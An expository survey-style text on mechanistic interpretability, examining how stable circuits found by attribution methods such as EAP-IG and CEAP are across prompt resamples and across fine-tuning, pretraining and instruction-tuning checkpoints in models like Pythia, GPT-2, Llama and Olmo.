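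If two seven-edge circuits share six edges, their Jaccard index is 6/8, or 0.75, which is already below the proposed threshold. If they share four, it is 4/10, close to the averages of 0.39 and 0.34 for the Llama models on this task. We can't tell from these small circuits whether overlap would be higher or lower in a circuit of several thousand edges. The larger circuit may have a large, stable core that outweighs the edges near the cut-off, or a long tail of weak edges that makes its overlap even lower.

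Many of these circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. Under bootstrap resampling, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on about two thirds of the prompts for indirect object identification and on three quarters or more for subject–verb agreement. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the behaviour.

Studies of other kinds of circuit have found intermediate levels of stability. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares circuits of sparse features found in Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, from two random draws of example prompts. For toxic text, the Jaccard index was 0.765 for edges and 0.861 for nodes. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it was 0.579 for edges and 0.622 for nodes. Nodes looked more stable than edges even though the model had not been trained between the two searches.

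In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied circuits in image models, defining a circuit as the set of edges needed to recognise one class of object. They found 20 circuits per class, each from a different sample of 128 images. About a third of the edges (34.5%) appeared in at least 90% of the runs for their class. Most types of edge that start at an attention head were much less reliable, and the majority of those edges appeared in fewer than half the runs. Overlap rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128.

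Their method removes edges one at a time and checks the effect by patching, without gradient estimates, so the instability is not limited to EAP-IG. Removing edges in sequence has its own weakness, because an early choice between two similar edges affects which edges seem unnecessary later.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the variation comes from the model's behaviour, since an edge that matters a great deal for one prompt may matter little for another. Méloux and colleagues measured exact patching effects for each prompt in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. EAP's gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the mean. They compared the two methods only on this model and two tasks because of the computation required.

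Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, but slowly. If two edges on either side of the cut-off have true average scores that differ by 5%, and each edge's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, then with 100 prompts each average has a standard error of 10%. Assuming the errors are independent, the two edges are ranked in the wrong order in about 36% of samples. With 1,000 prompts, this falls to about 13%. A large circuit has many edges near its cut-off, so some will cross it in almost every resample.

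The choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues ran seven combinations of settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They varied the scoring method, how an edge's scores were combined across prompts (a sum or a median), and the replacement activations (from a corrupted prompt or an average). They then compared each circuit with the most typical one, which they call the median circuit. On subject–verb agreement, the Jaccard index between the median circuit and the others ranged from 0.53 to 0.96. On Greater-Than, the median circuit used summed scores and average activations, and its index with a circuit that used median scores and corrupted-prompt activations was only 0.086.

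Differences in size explain some of these low values. The two Greater-Than circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so their index could not have exceeded 0.36. Their actual index of 0.086 means that they shared three edges. In the base Llama model, one scoring method gave a circuit of 448 edges for indirect object identification, while the median circuit had 7. Their index was only 0.016, but that is the maximum for these sizes, so the larger circuit must contain all seven edges of the smaller one. The disagreement is clearer in the instruction-tuned model, where two circuits for the same task had nine and six edges but shared only one.

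Varying several settings at once for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than produced 330 circuits. All of them left out the same 98.6% of the model's 32,491 edges. The remaining 464 edges each appeared in at least one circuit, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

*CIRCUS* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 25 settings of another discovery procedure. Only 2.5% of the edges appeared under every setting, and 73% appeared under fewer than half. Edges that appeared under every setting had about 70 times the average influence of edges that appeared only once. This suggests that the circuit has a stable core of strong edges and that the weaker edges vary with the settings, but the influence scores come from the discovery procedure itself. Removing edges and measuring the effect gave a rank correlation of only 0.29 between stability and effect.

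Using the same settings for both checkpoints avoids introducing a difference between their circuits, but other settings might have led to a different conclusion. Resampling the prompts won't reveal this, so the whole comparison needs to be repeated with at least one other scoring method.

### Better scores

Wu and colleagues traced some of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages slopes. The method multiplies the activation's total movement by the plain average of the slopes, as if the activation moved the same distance at every step. If most of the movement happens at steps where the output does not respond, EAP-IG gives those steps too little weight and exaggerates the edge's effect. Wu and colleagues' alternative, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the movement at that step and adds up the results.

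Wu and colleagues give an example in which the output is the sum of two branches, A and B, and the input moves in three equal stages. In branch A, the activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the slopes at those stages are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is therefore 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 1.11. In branch B, the activation moves by 1 at each stage with a constant slope of 1/3, so the true effect and the EAP-IG score are both 1. EAP-IG therefore ranks A above B, although patching B would change the output more. Conductance ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.67 for A and 1 for B.

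Conductance has been proven to rank branches correctly whenever the output is the sum of the branches. In a transformer, later layers mix the contributions of earlier ones, so the proof does not guarantee a correct ranking.

To test whether CEAP makes circuits more stable, they took about 10,000 prompts per task, drew four subsets of 1,000, and found a circuit from each. This gave six pairs of circuits to compare at every circuit size. They used two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters, and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. Both methods used 200 steps, far more than the usual five, so coarse steps do not explain the difference. CEAP's circuits were also about as faithful as EAP-IG's, though not consistently more faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing irrelevant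 edges.

CEAP can remove only the error from estimating the effects. The variation that Méloux and colleagues found in exact effects would remain even with a perfect scoring method.

### Different wording, different circuits

Wu and colleagues ran those stability tests separately for each prompt template, because they had found that changing the template can change the circuit. A template is a sentence pattern with slots for names, nouns or other words. Two templates for subject–verb agreement are "The [noun] from the [noun]" and "The [noun] that the [noun]".

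One study used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in various templates. In GPT-2 small, the subject–verb agreement templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Single-prompt circuits are noisy, but noise would have lowered the overlap within the groups as well, so it cannot explain the split. Circuits also depended on the template in the other tasks and in Pythia-160M, although the differences were more gradual for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small.

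In one example, the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" gave a circuit of 712 edges, and "The teachers the parent" gave one of 754. The two circuits shared 164 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.126), where chance alone would give about 17. When Wu and colleagues ran the second prompt through the first prompt's circuit, it was supposed to reproduce the model's preference for a plural verb over a singular one, but it reversed that preference, changing the difference in probability from +0.12 to −0.22.

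This result may well be compatible with the high overlap of 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, although the two seem to conflict. They had no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement, the task with the sharpest split. They also averaged scores over many prompts, which can give similar circuits each time even if no single prompt uses the whole circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that one comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in endless ways. When comparing checkpoints, if one resample contains more prompts from some templates than another does, the overlap will fall for a reason unrelated to sampling noise within a template. Every resample should therefore contain the same number of prompts from each template. It also helps to calculate the overlap for each template separately, because fine-tuning may have changed the circuit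 for one template but not for another.

### Comparing two checkpoints against the baseline

Comparing the overlap between the base and tuned circuits with the repeat-discovery baseline is unfair if the two checkpoints received the same prompts, as they normally do.

EAP-IG is deterministic apart from tiny numerical differences between runs, so an unchanged model with the same prompts and settings gives the same circuit and a Jaccard index of 1. With the settings fixed, the overlap falls below 1 only when the prompts change. When both checkpoints receive the same prompts, much of the noise from prompt sampling cancels, because a prompt that pushes a borderline edge into the base model's circuit will often do the same in the tuned model. A baseline from independently sampled prompt sets contains all of that noise, so it can hide a real change.

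If the baseline is an overlap of 1, any lower score counts as rewiring, even when very slight changes in the weights have only moved a few borderline edges across the cut-off.

A paired design avoids both errors. The researcher draws a number of resamples, say 20, and finds both the base circuit and the tuned circuit on each one. All the circuits should have the same number of edges. The researcher then calculates two averages, using only pairs of circuits from different resamples:

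- **Within-model overlap:** the overlap between two base circuits or between two tuned circuits, averaged over both models.
- **Between-model overlap:** the overlap between a base circuit and a tuned circuit.

Both averages now contain the same kind of sampling noise. If the two models were identical, the averages would be exactly equal, so a gap between them reflects a difference between the models.

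The algebra shows what this gap measures. Let $p_e$ be the proportion of resamples in which edge $e$ enters the base circuit, and $q_e$ the proportion in which it enters the tuned circuit. If the resamples are independent, two base circuits share $\sum_e p_e^2$ edges on average, two tuned circuits share $\sum_e q_e^2$, and a base circuit shares $\sum_e p_e q_e$ with a tuned one. The gap in the number of shared edges is therefore

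$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_e p_e^2 + \sum_e q_e^2\right) - \sum_e p_e q_e = \frac{1}{2}\sum_e (p_e - q_e)^2$$

The gap is zero only if every edge enters both models' circuits equally often. An edge whose frequency falls from 1 to 0 adds half an edge to the gap, while one that goes from 0.6 to 0.4 adds only 0.02. Borderline edges therefore add little unless their frequencies change a lot. The within-model figure has to include both models because, if the tuned model's circuits are simply noisier, comparing with the base model's baseline alone would count some of that noise as change.

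### An illustrative case

In this hypothetical example, every circuit has 100 edges. In each resample, the base model's circuit contains the same 80 core edges and a random 20 of 40 borderline edges. Two base circuits from different resamples therefore share all 80 core edges and, on average, 10 borderline ones.

Consider two possible effects of fine-tuning. In one, the core stays the same and only the choice of borderline edges shifts slightly. In the other, ten new edges also replace ten core edges. In both cases, the two models choose 18 of the same 20 borderline edges when they receive the same prompts. The average number of shared edges, with the corresponding Jaccard index in brackets, is:

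| Circuits compared | Core unchanged | Ten core edges replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, different prompts | 90 (0.82) | 90 (0.82) |
| Base and tuned, different prompts | 90 (0.82) | 80 (0.67) |
| Base and tuned, same prompts | 98 (0.96) | 88 (0.79) |

If ten core edges have changed, a researcher who compares the same-prompt overlap of 0.79 with the usual baseline of 0.82 will miss the change because the two values are so close. If the core is intact, a researcher who compares an overlap of 0.96 with 1 may report rewiring when only two borderline edges have moved. The paired comparison avoids both errors, because its gap is zero when the core is intact and ten shared edges when ten core edges have been replaced.

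The same-prompt overlap is still worth reporting because most studies publish it, but the edge frequencies are more informative. An edge that appears in 95% of base circuits and 5% of tuned ones is good evidence of rewiring, and a researcher can test that specific edge directly.

### Practical points

Each resample should contain as many prompts as were used to find the circuit under study. Overlap rises with the number of prompts, so subsets of 1,000 will overstate the noise in a circuit found from 10,000. Circuit size should match too, which is another reason not to borrow a baseline from a different study.

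Twenty resamples give 190 pairs of circuits within each model and 380 between the models, but the pairs are not independent because each circuit appears in many of them. A significance test that treats them as separate observations will give p-values that are far too small. One alternative is to swap the labels "base" and "tuned" at random within each resample, recalculate the gap, and repeat this many times. If the original gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from swapped labels, the difference is unlikely to be sampling noise.

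The design need not take much more computation than an ordinary comparison. An edge's score is an average over prompts, so a researcher can score each prompt once in each model, store the results, and form as many resamples as needed by averaging different selections. For 1,000 prompts and 390,000 edges, the scores take up about 1.6 gigabytes per model.

A clear gap shows that these two checkpoints differ, but not that another fine-tuning run on the same data would change the same edges. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained small add-on modules to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges and repeated the training with different random seeds. The resulting circuits had edge Jaccard indices of 0.53 to 0.83. However, 89% to 95% of one circuit's edges typically reappeared in the other, so the smaller circuits lay largely inside the larger ones. To separate the effect of the training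 data from random variation between runs, a researcher would have to fine-tune the base model several times and compare the tuned models with one another as well as with the base model.

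## Experiments that follow circuits through a fine-tuning run

Researchers who save several checkpoints during fine-tuning can find a circuit in each one and see when and where in the network its parts change, and whether the changes shrink as training continues. Wang and colleagues did this with arithmetic problems in a 2025 ICML paper, which is the main source of the claim that fine-tuning leaves a circuit's nodes largely in place and changes the edges between them.

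### Arithmetic that the base model gets wrong

Earlier researchers had mostly fine-tuned models on tasks the models could already do. GPT-2, for instance, gets about 98% of indirect object identification prompts right without further training. Fine-tuning on such tasks mainly strengthened existing mechanisms, as in a 2024 study of entity tracking by Prakash and colleagues. Wang and colleagues argued that this may not hold for tasks a model does badly, so they chose tasks of that kind.

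They wrote five kinds of problem: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. Addition and subtraction came in five versions, with numbers up to 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500. Their main model, Pythia-1.4B, solved 18.3% of the addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 before fine-tuning and about 80% afterwards. Its accuracy on number sequences rose from 15.7% to over 90%. They trained on 80% of the problems and kept the rest for measuring accuracy and finding circuits.

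Most of the training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and their shared dimension, called the rank, limits how complex it can be. At rank 32, LoRA trained 1.7% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and scored 80.5% on the problems within 300, compared with 79.2% for full fine-tuning.

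Wang and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the base model and ten later checkpoints, and kept the top 5% of edges for each. In a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, that is more than 11,000 edges. For addition and subtraction, the corrupted prompt changed the operation, for example from plus to minus, but kept the same numbers. The resulting circuit therefore tends to include edges whose signals depend on the operation. An edge that carries the same information about the numbers in both prompts scores close to zero, even if the calculation depends on it.

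The base model's circuits were already fairly faithful. During fine-tuning, faithfulness stayed above 80% on the five main tasks and above 70% on addition and subtraction with larger numbers. By this measure, the circuits before and after training were of similar quality, although the models' accuracy differed greatly.

### Edges change faster than nodes

To summarise a whole run in one number, Wang and colleagues calculated a change rate, which they gave as a percentage:

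$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,S}$$

The run has $n$ steps, each leading from one checkpoint to the next. The number of nodes or edges that enter or leave the circuit in step $i$ is $c_i$, and the number in the first circuit is $S$. On addition and subtraction, sequences, and least common multiples, the rate of change for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes in the other tasks.

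During fine-tuning, new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and most of the added or removed edges were in the middle layers. The early layers hardly changed. For tasks other than addition and subtraction, the circuits relied more on the later layers.

Wang and colleagues repeated the addition and subtraction experiment with GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, two other open models, and again found that edges changed more than nodes. OPT-6.7B had the highest change rates, and the researchers concluded that larger models change more. But the three models come from different families, so size may not be the reason.

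They also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning and with two other methods that train few parameters. AdaLoRA moves rank between weight matrices during training, giving more to those that seem more important. IA3 learns only vectors that scale the model's keys, values and MLP activations. The edge rate was higher than the node rate under all four methods, though both rates were lower under IA3, which has the fewest trainable parameters.

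Fine-tuning with IA3 moved edges in and out of the top 5%, even though IA3 only rescales existing signals. This is close to pure reweighting, although scaling the keys can also change which tokens a head attends to. Reweighting can therefore push edges across a cut-off, so a change in which edges pass it does not by itself show rewiring.

### What the change rate leaves out

The change rate averages the changes between consecutive checkpoints, so an edge that leaves the circuit and later returns counts twice, even though it is in the circuit at both the start and end of the run. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and at each of ten steps five edges leave and five enter. The change rate is 10% regardless of which edges move. If the same two groups of five edges swap at every step, the last circuit is identical to the first. If the edges that leave are always original ones and never return, only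 50 of the original edges remain, and the Jaccard index between the first and last circuits is 0.33.

Wang and colleagues also drew diagrams of the edges added and removed between the first and last circuits, and these show lasting changes. But the ratio of two to three comes from the stepwise rate.

The rate also depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Each weight update used 32 problems, so fine-tuning took about 500 updates for sequences and 100 for multiplication and division. If the ten checkpoints were evenly spaced, they would be about 50 updates apart for sequences and 10 for multiplication and division. A lower change rate for multiplication and division could simply reflect fewer updates between checkpoints. The spacing does not affect the comparison of nodes with edges within one task, since both rates use the same checkpoints.

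That comparison has a different problem, the saturation calculated earlier. A random 5% of the edges would touch practically every node. Real circuits are more concentrated, so some nodes do enter and leave, but a node that touches dozens of selected edges can lose most of them and still count as unchanged. The nodes that enter or leave will mostly be those attached by one or two edges, when those edges cross the cut-off. Some gap between the two rates would therefore appear even if fine-tuning had no special effect on edges. Giving each node its own score and ranking the nodes separately would better test whether nodes are really more stable.

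Wang and colleagues measured how much circuits vary within one model, but for a different purpose. They altered between 10% and 90% of the prompts (for example, changing 7 + 12 to 7 + 15), found a new circuit each time, and calculated the edge Jaccard index between it and the original. The pre-trained and fine-tuned models both scored much higher than a model with random weights. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that the circuits were meaningful even where the model's answers were wrong.

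They did not use these scores to correct the change between checkpoints, although it is easy to put the two on one scale. If two circuits of equal size have a Jaccard index of $J$, the edges that differ, as a fraction of one circuit, come to

$$\frac{2(1-J)}{1+J}$$

An index of 0.9 between two circuits from the same unchanged model is thus equivalent to a change rate of 10.5%, and an index of 0.8 to 22%. Discovery noise can be this large. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted three circuits from an unchanged Pythia-70m, and only 68–73% of edges recurred in all three. A fair correction for this noise would need the paired design from the previous section.

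### Are the changed edges important?

Edge changes became fewer as accuracy levelled off. If they were only discovery noise, we would not expect them to decline, so at least some of them must reflect training. But weights usually move less late in training, because the errors that drive the updates have shrunk, and node changes declined too. The decline is good evidence that the circuits respond to training, but it does not show that the learning happens in the edges.

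Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the changed edges matter, fine-tuning should work better when it concentrates on the layers that contain them. They tested this with a method called CircuitLoRA, which needs a circuit from before fine-tuning and one from after it. It calculates how much each edge differs between the two, adds up the differences by layer, and selects the five layers with the most change. It then fine-tunes the model with a higher LoRA rank in those layers, for example 32 instead of 8. The control, RandomLoRA, gives the higher rank to five layers picked at random, so it trains the same number of parameters.

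The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Ordinary LoRA at rank 16 trained slightly more parameters than the other two methods. The last column gives CircuitLoRA's learning rate in its five selected layers; the rate in all other layers was 0.0003.

| Task | LoRA, rank 16 | RandomLoRA | CircuitLoRA | Learning rate in selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction within 300 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 | 0.0004 or 0.0005 |
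| Multiplication and division | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 | 0.0002 |
| Sequences | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 | 0.0006 |
| Least common multiple | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 0.0004 |
| Function evaluation | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 | 0.0004 |

CircuitLoRA beat RandomLoRA by an average of 4 percentage points and ordinary LoRA by about 2.5 when the four other number ranges were included. The placement of the extra rank therefore seems to matter.

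The learning rates complicate this comparison. In most tasks, the selected layers had a higher learning rate as well as a higher rank, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the same was true of RandomLoRA's layers. The largest gain over random layers, 10.5 points on sequences, came with the highest learning rate, and the smallest, 0.5 points on multiplication and division, came with the lowest. A ceiling effect may explain part of this pattern, since accuracy on multiplication and division was already above 95%. A larger configuration, with ranks of 32 and 64, also provides a counterexample. On least common multiples, CircuitLoRA beat random layers by one point even though the selected layers had a learning rate of only 0.00006.

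Even if learning rates explain none of the gain, the experiment provides little evidence about edges in particular. CircuitLoRA chooses layers, and ranking them by changes in their nodes or by how far their weights moved in the first run might have picked the same five. Wang and colleagues did not test such rankings. They also describe the key edges as those whose scores changed most, so a layer could qualify because its edges were reweighted, becoming stronger or weaker without leaving the circuit.

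A further experiment suggests that the exact edges are not essential. For two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, Wang and colleagues chose the layers either from the circuit for the two-step task itself or from the combined circuits for its two component tasks. The task's own circuit and the combined one shared 69 of their top 100 edges but only 470 of their top 1,000. Accuracy was 67.2% with layers from the task's own circuit, 65.5% with layers from the combined circuit, and 62.3% with random layers. The combined circuit therefore gave about two thirds of the improvement over random layers.

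CircuitLoRA also requires a complete fine-tuning run before the real one can begin, which limits its practical use. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) proposes to estimate the tuned model's circuit from a short trial run, by extrapolating from the small change in weights it produces. In a test with Mistral-7B on indirect object identification, the trial used 1% of the training data. Trials with a lower learning rate and fewer epochs (passes through the data) gave circuits that shared more of their top 50 components with the fully tuned model's circuit.

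### Indirect object identification: the same heads, but stronger

Wang and colleagues contrast their results with those in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), for which Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect object identification for between 1 and 100 epochs. Researchers had worked out the model's circuit for this task in detail and sorted its attention heads by role. Name movers copy the correct name to the output. S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name, and backup name movers take over if the main ones stop working. Negative name movers make the correct name less likely.

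Chhabra and colleagues looked for these roles again after each period of training. The average logit difference rose from 3.55 in the original model to 6.32 after one epoch and 26.83 after 100. Existing heads, including the negative name movers, had stronger effects in the same roles, and some additional heads took on those roles too. They found no new kind of mechanism. After three epochs, a backup name mover in layer 10 had become a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the logit difference had risen from 0.4 to 1.8.

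They also ran the original circuit inside each tuned model to see how much the additional heads contributed. After three epochs, the new circuit gave a logit difference of 11.50 and the original circuit fell 2.2 short of that, so the original parts accounted for about 81% of the effect. After 100 epochs, they accounted for 98%. Meanwhile, the circuit grew from 1.92% of the model after one epoch to 2.68% after 100. This size difference means the Jaccard index between the one-epoch and 100-epoch circuits cannot exceed 0.72. An overlap measure would therefore show increasing change while the additions were becoming less important.

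Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on sentences with the wrong name at the end, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs the logit difference was −11.06. The main name mover in layer 9 now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the correct one, and the negative name movers had also reversed. Most of the change was in heads that already belonged to the circuit, so a list of head labels would have looked much the same even though the behaviour had reversed. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original roles.

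Some amplification occurred even without training on the task. GPT-2 had a logit difference of 5.39 after tuning on general instructions and 4.5 after tuning on mathematical text. After tuning on Wikipedia articles, the difference was 3.46, about the same as in the original model.

The two studies differ in method as well as in task, so they cannot establish that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit when the model already knows the task and rewires it when the model does not. Chhabra and colleagues identified a small circuit largely by hand and asked what each head did, an approach that tends to find continuity. Wang and colleagues counted thousands of edges above a cut-off, many of them presumably weak, and this tends to find turnover. Chhabra and colleagues did use EAP-IG for one further task, Greater-Than, and described the tuned circuit as similar to the original, but they did not count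 the shared edges. Applying one method to both kinds of task would show whether the task explains the difference, but neither group did this.

### Checkpoints from pretraining

Circuits also change during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked these changes in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using the public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which cover 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance on a task.

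Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which responds to an item in a series by promoting the next one, lost this function late in training, just as a head in layer 11 was gaining it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant throughout.

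Tigges and colleagues tested whether the overall algorithm had changed by measuring how much of the effect at each stage of the indirect object circuit came from the expected type of head, whichever heads those were at the time. The share stayed above 70% for the last stage, in which heads directly promote or suppress names. It was generally above 50% at the other stages, and no stage showed a sudden shift. So, at least on a simple task, the algorithm can stay the same while the heads that carry it out are replaced, although a node comparison would count each replacement as a change.

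The overlap results of Tigges and colleagues do not match those of Wang and colleagues well. Larger Pythia models generally had more stable circuits, whereas OPT-6.7B, the largest model in the arithmetic study, changed the most. Tigges and colleagues also found that edge overlap with the final circuit rose more smoothly than node overlap, but they weighted their edge measure, which may explain the smoothness.

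*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives a clearer example of rewiring. Pythia-1B learns subject–verb agreement early in pretraining. At first, information about whether the subject is singular or plural travels mainly through a head in layer 15. Long after the model has learned the behaviour, a head in layer 13 takes over, and the neurons in the circuit change which head they feed or read from.

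### Learning new facts

Continual pretraining lies between pretraining and fine-tuning. An already trained model keeps learning from new text in the same way as before. In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used it to teach four small models made-up facts, such as where people lived and worked, about 50,000 fictional people and real celebrities. They used EAP-IG to find the circuits for recalling these facts, keeping a fixed number of edges in each model. They kept 8,000 edges in GPT-2 small (about a quarter of its edges) and 50,000 in Phi-1.5, the largest model (less than 6%).

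Ou and colleagues compared the circuit at each checkpoint with the one at the end of training. The Jaccard index rose steadily for both nodes and edges. The rise alone is little evidence that the circuit was stabilizing, since the index must reach 1 at the end. A circuit of 100 edges that swapped ten original edges for new ones at each of ten steps would also grow steadily more like its final version, even though it kept changing at the same rate.

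The shape of the curve is more informative. In that example, the Jaccard index would rise faster and faster, because each additional shared edge raises it by more than the last. Ou and colleagues instead found that it rose quickly at first and more slowly after a turning point, so the circuits did change most at the beginning. The turning point came after epoch 7 of 25 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 of 15 in GPT-2 medium, and the first epoch in the two larger models.

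A second measure changed pace at the same time. Ou and colleagues divided each edge's absolute score by the circuit's total, to get its share $P(e)$, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_{e} P(e)\log P(e)$$

Entropy is high when many edges have similar scores and low when a few dominate. With natural logarithms, it is 1.39 for four edges with equal shares and 0.94 for shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Entropy fell during training, quickly at first and then more slowly. Ou and colleagues call the time before the turning point the formation phase and the time after it the optimisation phase. In their account, the model first assembles the circuit and then makes better use of it.

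They tested this in GPT-2 small by fixing the set of edges and varying the weights. They took the edge sets from four checkpoints (the first, the ones just before and just after the turning point, and the last) and ran each set at every checkpoint, counting how often the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Performance did not improve with any of the sets during formation. It improved with all four during optimisation, but the two later sets ended up performing 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. This is better evidence of rewiring than any overlap score, because the later edges carried knowledge that the earlier ones did not. It is also evidence of reweighting, because even the original edges recalled more facts as the weights changed.

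The changes within the circuits are consistent with this. During formation, the circuits gained mover heads, which extract information about the subject of a sentence, and lost relation heads, which respond to the kind of fact in question. Most of these changes were in the middle and later layers, roughly where Wang and colleagues had found changes in their arithmetic circuits.

After the circuit in GPT-2 small had settled, Ou and colleagues trained the model on a second set of biographies for ten epochs, and more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed. Mixing in some examples from the first set reduced how much of that set the model forgot.

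*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes less orderly changes in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Across five training runs, it compares each circuit with the base model's. Overlap dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling, while the circuits' ability to recall facts rose and fell from one epoch to the next.

Some of the contrast with Ou and colleagues comes from the choice of reference circuit. As a circuit changes during a run, its overlap with the first circuit can fall while its overlap with the last rises. The findings still conflict on whether the circuit stabilises, which would be easier to judge if both studies had reported overlap with the first circuit, with the last, and between neighbouring checkpoints.

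### Medical questions: stable MLP blocks and changing heads

Xilin Wang's Brown University undergraduate thesis, *Unveiling Biomedical Question Answering Pathways in Large Language Models* (2025), studies a more realistic task: answering yes-or-no questions about medical research abstracts from PubMedQA. It compares Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct before and after LoRA training on about 211,000 such questions, with no checkpoints in between. The corrupted prompts leave out the abstract, so the circuits should contain the parts of the model that use it.

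The two models shared 17 of their top 100 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.09. Their circuits included 55 and 56 attention heads and shared 28 of them, for an index of 0.34. Every MLP block except the last appeared in both circuits. The thesis suggests that MLP blocks provide a stable store of medical knowledge while attention heads adapt to the task. But the model has only 16 MLP blocks and more than 500 heads, and MLP blocks tend to appear in circuits for many tasks, so their presence here is weak evidence that they store medical knowledge. The overlap between heads is more impressive, since two random selections of that size would share only about six.

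The low edge overlap is harder to interpret. The thesis scored edges with plain EAP on 100 prompts and gives no faithfulness scores. At 32 edges, the original model's circuit consisted of four unconnected pieces, some of which could not have carried a signal from input to output. Removing the abstract lowered the original model's logit difference only from 0.61 to 0.38, so the method had only a small effect to detect. After fine-tuning, the drop was larger, from 2.17 to 1.44, but the edge scores were much smaller, which also suggests that EAP scores are a poor guide to effect size.

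The tuned model had also learned to answer "yes" almost every time. It was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "yes". Its accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, but its macro F1, which gives equal weight to the "yes" and "no" answers, fell from 0.63 to 0.51. Some of the new edges may therefore belong to a circuit for answering "yes".

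## Comparisons of released base and instruction-tuned models

Wang and colleagues trained models on one kind of problem at a time and saved checkpoints along the way. But most people use models that a developer has already tuned for general use, and researchers who want to explain those models have only the checkpoints the developer published. These are usually a base model and an instruction-tuned one, with long and varied training between them.

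This post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers may follow, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Developers often withhold the data and some of the steps, so researchers can't tell whether post-training covered the behaviour they are studying, which stage changed the model's circuit, or whether the circuit changed and later changed back.

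The Olmo models are an exception, because their developers publish checkpoints from each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 are related. The instruction-tuned version descends from the reasoning version, which nobody could infer from the first and last checkpoints alone. Its training started from a checkpoint already trained on about 2.3 million written-out chains of reasoning, and continued on another 2.2 million examples without them.

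Studies of the intermediate Olmo checkpoints suggest that SFT changes the model more than later training stages do. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-7B failed 194 of 400 recall tests as a base model, 58 after SFT, and 49 and 48 after the two later stages. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) measures how much each part of a prompt contributes to an Olmo 3 model's errors and finds that these contributions also shift most during SFT. Neither study compares circuits. The results also don't show that imitation itself changes a model more than rewards do, because SFT comes first and, in Olmo 3's reasoning version, uses more than ten times as many examples as preference tuning.

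### When the prompt contradicts a known fact

Pandere and colleagues compared Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B with their instruction-tuned versions. They studied what a model does when the prompt contradicts a fact it has learned, a behaviour that instruction tuning might well affect. The facts concerned athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capital cities. They kept only facts for which the true and false answers were each a single token, which left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, well over half of them about athletes.

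Each falsehood came in two forms. The short form stated it in one sentence, then began the sentence again for the model to complete. The long form surrounded the falsehood with several sentences of invented evidence. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each model repeated the falsehood.

| Model family | Short form, base | Short form, tuned | Long form, base | Long form, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
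| Llama | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100 | 87.8 |
| Gemma | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to accept a false statement without evidence, but they still accepted most of the falsehoods that came with evidence. When the tuned models rejected a falsehood, they did not always give the fact they had learned. Gemma gave neither the false answer nor the learned one on 48 of the short prompts after tuning, and on none before.

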